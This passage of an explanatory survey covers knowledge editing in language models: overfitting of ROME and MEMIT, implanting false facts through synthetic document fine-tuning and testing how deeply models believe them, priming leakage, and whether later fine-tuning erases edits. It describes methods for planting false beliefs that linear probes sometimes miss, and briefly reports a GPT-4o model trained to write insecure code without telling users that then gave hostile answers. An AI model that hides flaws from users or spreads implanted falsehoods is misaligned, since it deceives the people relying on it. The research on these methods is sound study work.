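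| Fine-tuning | 91.7 | 93.1 | 97.3 | 66.9 | 49.6 |
| ROME | 67.3 | 18.4 | 43.0 | 30.2 | 65.8 |
| MEMIT | 75.3 | 18.6 | 45.7 | 28.6 | 60.8 |

After a MEMIT edit, the model usually assigns "Philadelphia" a higher probability than "musician" as Spike Hughes's profession. ROME and MEMIT overfit mainly to the subject, while fine-tuning overfits to the subject and the relation almost equally. This difference is expected from the update equations, because ROME and MEMIT use only the subject's key, whereas a fine-tuning gradient also includes the keys of the relation's wording.

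The fine-tuning baseline is trained only on the text of a single fact. It uses none of the protections that worked elsewhere, such as training on true facts about other subjects or KLOD's penalty on the non-target distribution. Like the CounterFact score, the rates compare only two answers.

### Part of the overfitting comes from the search settings

How much MEMIT overfits also depends on how it searches for the target vector. Ye and colleagues point out that most locate-then-edit methods inherited a high learning rate of 0.5 for this search. At that rate, the vector becomes extremely long, and even after a cap shortens it, it remains well outside the normal range for hidden states.

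They lowered the learning rate to 0.01 and allowed 100 steps instead of 25. On Llama 3.1 8B, this version of MEMIT did better on every EVOKE measure they compared than MEMIT-LTI, which adds three penalties to reduce overfitting but keeps the high learning rate. These runs also used a looser cap than the original GPT-J experiments, with a factor of 4 instead of 0.75, so the overfitting rates in the table may not apply to MEMIT at its original settings.

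Ye and colleagues explain the sensitivity with an argument about identifiability. An edit request supplies data for one prompt, and many different models fit that data perfectly, including one that has learned where Spike Hughes came from and one that outputs "Philadelphia" whenever his name appears. Nothing in the request favours the first, so the result depends on features of the method such as the layer, the learning rate and the cap on the vector. The argument applies equally to fine-tuning on a single prompt, and it suggests why adding more varied training data helps so much.

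### Multi-hop questions in a normal chat

The usual multi-hop test checks which answer the model gives immediately after the question. Ye and colleagues tested whether edited models would use the new fact when they could work in steps, as chat models normally do. They sent the models the same questions as ordinary user messages, without asking for step-by-step reasoning. Another language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored how well each reply used the new fact to reach its conclusion. Its scores on 100 replies had a correlation of 0.88 with human raters' scores.

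ROME and MEMIT did surprisingly well, at 55 and 52 on Llama and 66 and 61 on Qwen. In a chat, the model can write out the first step, and the second step then becomes a direct question about Philadelphia. If the first fact is $\varphi_1$ and the second is $\varphi_2$, the model has to compute

$$\varphi_2(\varphi_1(\text{Spike Hughes})).$$

The edit changes only $\varphi_1$, and the model can already do the rest. The ROME-edited Qwen gave the first step and then the second in 81 percent of its correct replies, compared with 75 percent for the unedited model. Writing out the intermediate answer should also reduce the problem of deeper layers, because the next subject then appears in the text.

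The scores are average ratings, not shares of correct answers. For ROME on Qwen, 57 percent of replies got the top rating and 24 percent got zero, so a reply usually reflected the edit either fully or not at all.

Ye and colleagues conclude that this ability grows with the model's general ability. Across the four models they tested, MEMIT's score rises from 47 to 61 and ROME's from 50 to 66. But fine-tuning's scores are 33, 18, 17 and 50 in the same order, so a stronger model doesn't reliably make up for a damaging edit. Four models from three families are also too few to establish a trend.

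The chat test used only multi-hop questions, so it doesn't show whether an edited model would give "Philadelphia" as Spike Hughes's profession in a chat. Some of the successful replies also contain invented details that nobody asked for and that make the false fact more coherent. After MEMIT changed the original language of the play *Mariana Pineda* from Spanish to Tamil, Qwen correctly listed places where Tamil is an official language, but it described the work as a Tamil epic poem. After another edit moved a German railway station to Switzerland, Qwen placed the station in the canton of Aargau.

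### How deeply a model believes an implanted fact

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model treats an implanted fact like something it learned in its original training. They tried to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, one at a time. The facts ranged from plausible news, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS, to obvious errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

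A bare fact often leaves its consequences open. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, would a year still have the same length? The researchers therefore wrote a description several paragraphs long of a world in which each fact was true, and used three methods to implant it:

- Prompting put the claim in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 versions, and the researchers kept the most convincing.
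- AlphaEdit received each clause of the description as a separate edit.
- Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) trained the model with LoRA on 40,000 generated articles, textbook passages and other documents that assumed the fact was true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

The tests of depth covered how the model used a false fact, whether it held to the fact when challenged, and how it represented the fact internally. For the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, one test asked the model to write code for a smart oven. Another asked it to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. To challenge the model, the researchers told it that its training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles, asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and had a second model argue against it over four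 turns.

Prompted models used the false facts in their work but often gave them up when challenged. SDF models used them and mostly defended them, except for the most obviously false ones. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often implanting one aspect of a fact without the rest.

Whether a model treated a claim as true could also depend on the question. The SDF model trained on the inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

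For the internal test, Slocum and colleagues trained linear probes, classifiers that read a model's hidden states, to distinguish true from false statements. After prompting or SDF, standard probes mostly classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false. In a stricter test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes specifically to pick out the false ones. These probes caught most of the false facts. They missed SDF facts about recent events, including every fact dated after the model's training data ended and three of the five dated before. Catching a false fact doesn't prove that the model disbelieved it, because the synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probes may have picked up on that.

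### Is the difference in the method or the data?

SDF used far more text than AlphaEdit. Its documents averaged about 500 tokens and totalled 20 million tokens for one fact. AlphaEdit, which is designed for short facts, received a list of single sentences. The comparison shows which procedure implants a fact more deeply, but it can't separate the effect of gradient descent from that of the documents.

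Two further experiments suggest that the data matter most. When the researchers kept the number of training texts at 40,000 but replaced the varied documents with paraphrases of one description, the models did about as well on direct questions but much worse on tests of indirect consequences. When they reduced the LoRA update from rank 64 to rank 1, the models did much worse after one pass through the documents but performed strongly after ten. A very small update can therefore implant a fact deeply if the training covers enough contexts.

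Belief usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 training documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, and less plausible facts needed more. The probability the unedited model gave to the false answer predicted much of the variation in success, with an $r^2$ near 0.6 on most tests.

Models trained with SDF tended to bring up the implanted fact in reply to unrelated questions unless the researchers put a short tag in front of every synthetic document and mixed in the web pages. The belief depth tests don't measure this problem, so SDF's success on them doesn't show that it has good locality.

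### New facts that leak into unrelated answers

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, measured such leakage, which they call priming, after training on a single text. One of their texts claims that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model completed "The color of polluted water is" with "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion".

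They generated 1,320 texts around 12 keywords, which were colours, places, jobs and foods. In each run, one text took a place in a training batch of eight for 20 to 40 consecutive batches, alongside ordinary training data. For a keyword $w$ and a set of unrelated prompts $x$ on the same theme, the priming score is

$$S_{\text{prime}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{P_{\text{after}}(w \mid x)}{P_{\text{before}}(w \mid x)}\right].$$

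The best predictor of this score was the probability the model gave the keyword in its original context before training. Priming occurred when this probability was below about one in a thousand, with very little above that threshold. The pattern held for PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama models. It appeared after only three presentations of a text, even when 20 batches separated each presentation from the next. Priming was much weaker on prompts about other themes, so a colour spread mainly to questions about colours.

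The new answers in CounterFact edits usually start with very low probabilities, so these edits should be the sort of training data that primes most. Ren and Sutherland had found a similar spread between training questions.

The priming score can exaggerate small changes, though. If "vermilion" rises from 0.00001 to 0.001 and all other words keep their ratios, its score is 100, but the KL divergence is only about 0.001 nats. However, Sun and colleagues report that higher keyword probabilities led the models to write the keywords more often.

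Two changes to training reduced priming without preventing the model from learning the text:

- Rewriting the text to introduce the surprising keyword through intermediate ideas raised the keyword's probability before training. For the texts that primed most, this lowered the score by a median of 75 percent in PaLM-2 and 50 percent in Gemma and Llama.
- Discarding the largest 8 percent of the parameter updates and keeping the rest lowered the score by a median of 96 percent in PaLM-2. Predictions on Wikipedia text didn't get worse.

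The first result is good evidence that low keyword probability helps cause priming, because the rewriting changed that probability while keeping the content. The second is harder to explain. Keeping only the largest 15 percent of updates preserved both the learning and the priming, so the new fact doesn't seem to depend on the largest updates, but much of the priming does, and the researchers don't know why. Learning and priming rose together during training in PaLM-2 but not in Gemma or Llama, so there may be no single mechanism.

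Narrow training can also change behaviour far beyond individual words. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to some questions that had nothing to do with code. The effect disappeared when the training requests asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class, so it depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions as well as on the code. A locality test made of factual questions wouldn't detect this change.

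### What later fine-tuning does to an edit

Developers often fine-tune a model again for a new task, which may erase an earlier edit. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested this in 254 configurations in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* They edited models with MEMIT, AlphaEdit or MEND, then fine-tuned them on data unrelated to the edits, mostly commonsense questions. The table shows success rates on zsRE before and after LoRA fine-tuning.

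| | MEMIT: before | MEMIT: after | AlphaEdit: before | AlphaEdit: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 100 edits | 99.1 | 88.8 | 99.3 | 84.7 |
| GPT-J, 10,000 edits | 96.6 | 66.5 | 89.8 | 50.0 |
| GPT-2 XL, 100 edits | 80.0 | 58.4 | 97.2 | 67.8 |
| GPT-2 XL, 10,000 edits | 62.6 | 20.3 | 62.3 | 25.8 |
| Llama-2 7B, 100 edits | 86.0 | 76.3 | 93.3 | 58.0 |
| Llama-2 7B, 10,000 edits | 48.6 | 48.6 | 84.3 | 46.0 |

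AlphaEdit lost more than MEMIT in five of the six rows. The last row exaggerates the difference, because most of MEMIT's edits had already failed and few were left to lose. The pattern reverses in some settings. On CounterFact with GPT-J, 10,000 AlphaEdit edits showed no loss after LoRA fine-tuning, while MEMIT lost almost 5 points.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit is fragile because it writes into directions that ordinary text hardly uses, so the fine-tuning loss doesn't penalise changes there. This explanation is incomplete because, by the gradient formula, training on texts with no component in those directions wouldn't change the weights there. Something else has to cause the change, such as the way Adam and LoRA depart from the plain gradient, or a shift in the edited subject's key when lower layers change.

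On average, updating all the weights removed more edits than LoRA did, but the effect varied widely between models. After 100 MEMIT edits, updating all the weights lowered the success rate by only 1 point on GPT-J, but from 86 to 23 percent on Llama-2. Some of the published figures also conflict. For GPT-J given 10,000 zsRE edits with AlphaEdit and then fine-tuned with DoRA, a variant of LoRA, the reported success rate falls by 66 points, but the reported share of successful edits lost is zero.

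The researchers then looked for a way to remove edits deliberately, which would help against malicious ones. They made 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama-2 using the CounterFact dataset, then fine-tuned different sets of layers.

| Layers fine-tuned | Edits that still succeed (%) | Score on the new task |
|---|---|---|
| All | 90.6 | 81.0 |
| Only the edited layers | 57.8 | 65.4 |
| Only the other layers | 60.3 | 72.5 |

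Training only the edited layers removed the most edits, but it lowered performance on the new task by almost 16 points, a drop Cheng and colleagues call modest. Training only the other layers removed nearly as many edits with about half the drop, even though it left the edited matrices untouched. With 100 edits, the drop was only 1 point. The researchers suggest that concentrating training in fewer layers changes each layer more, which disturbs the edit more.

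This ordering needs confirmation, because the paper's main results show only 66 percent of 100 AlphaEdit edits still in place after LoRA, while the layer experiment reports 98 percent still in place after fine-tuning all layers of the same model on the same dataset. The study also doesn't include facts implanted by ordinary fine-tuning, so it can't show whether those would last longer than a localised edit.

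Even the most effective setting left the new answer ahead of the old one for 58 percent of the edits, compared with 20 percent in an unedited model. Removing an edit doesn't always restore the original fact. One edit changed the workplace of the engraver Laurent Cars from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model placed him in London.
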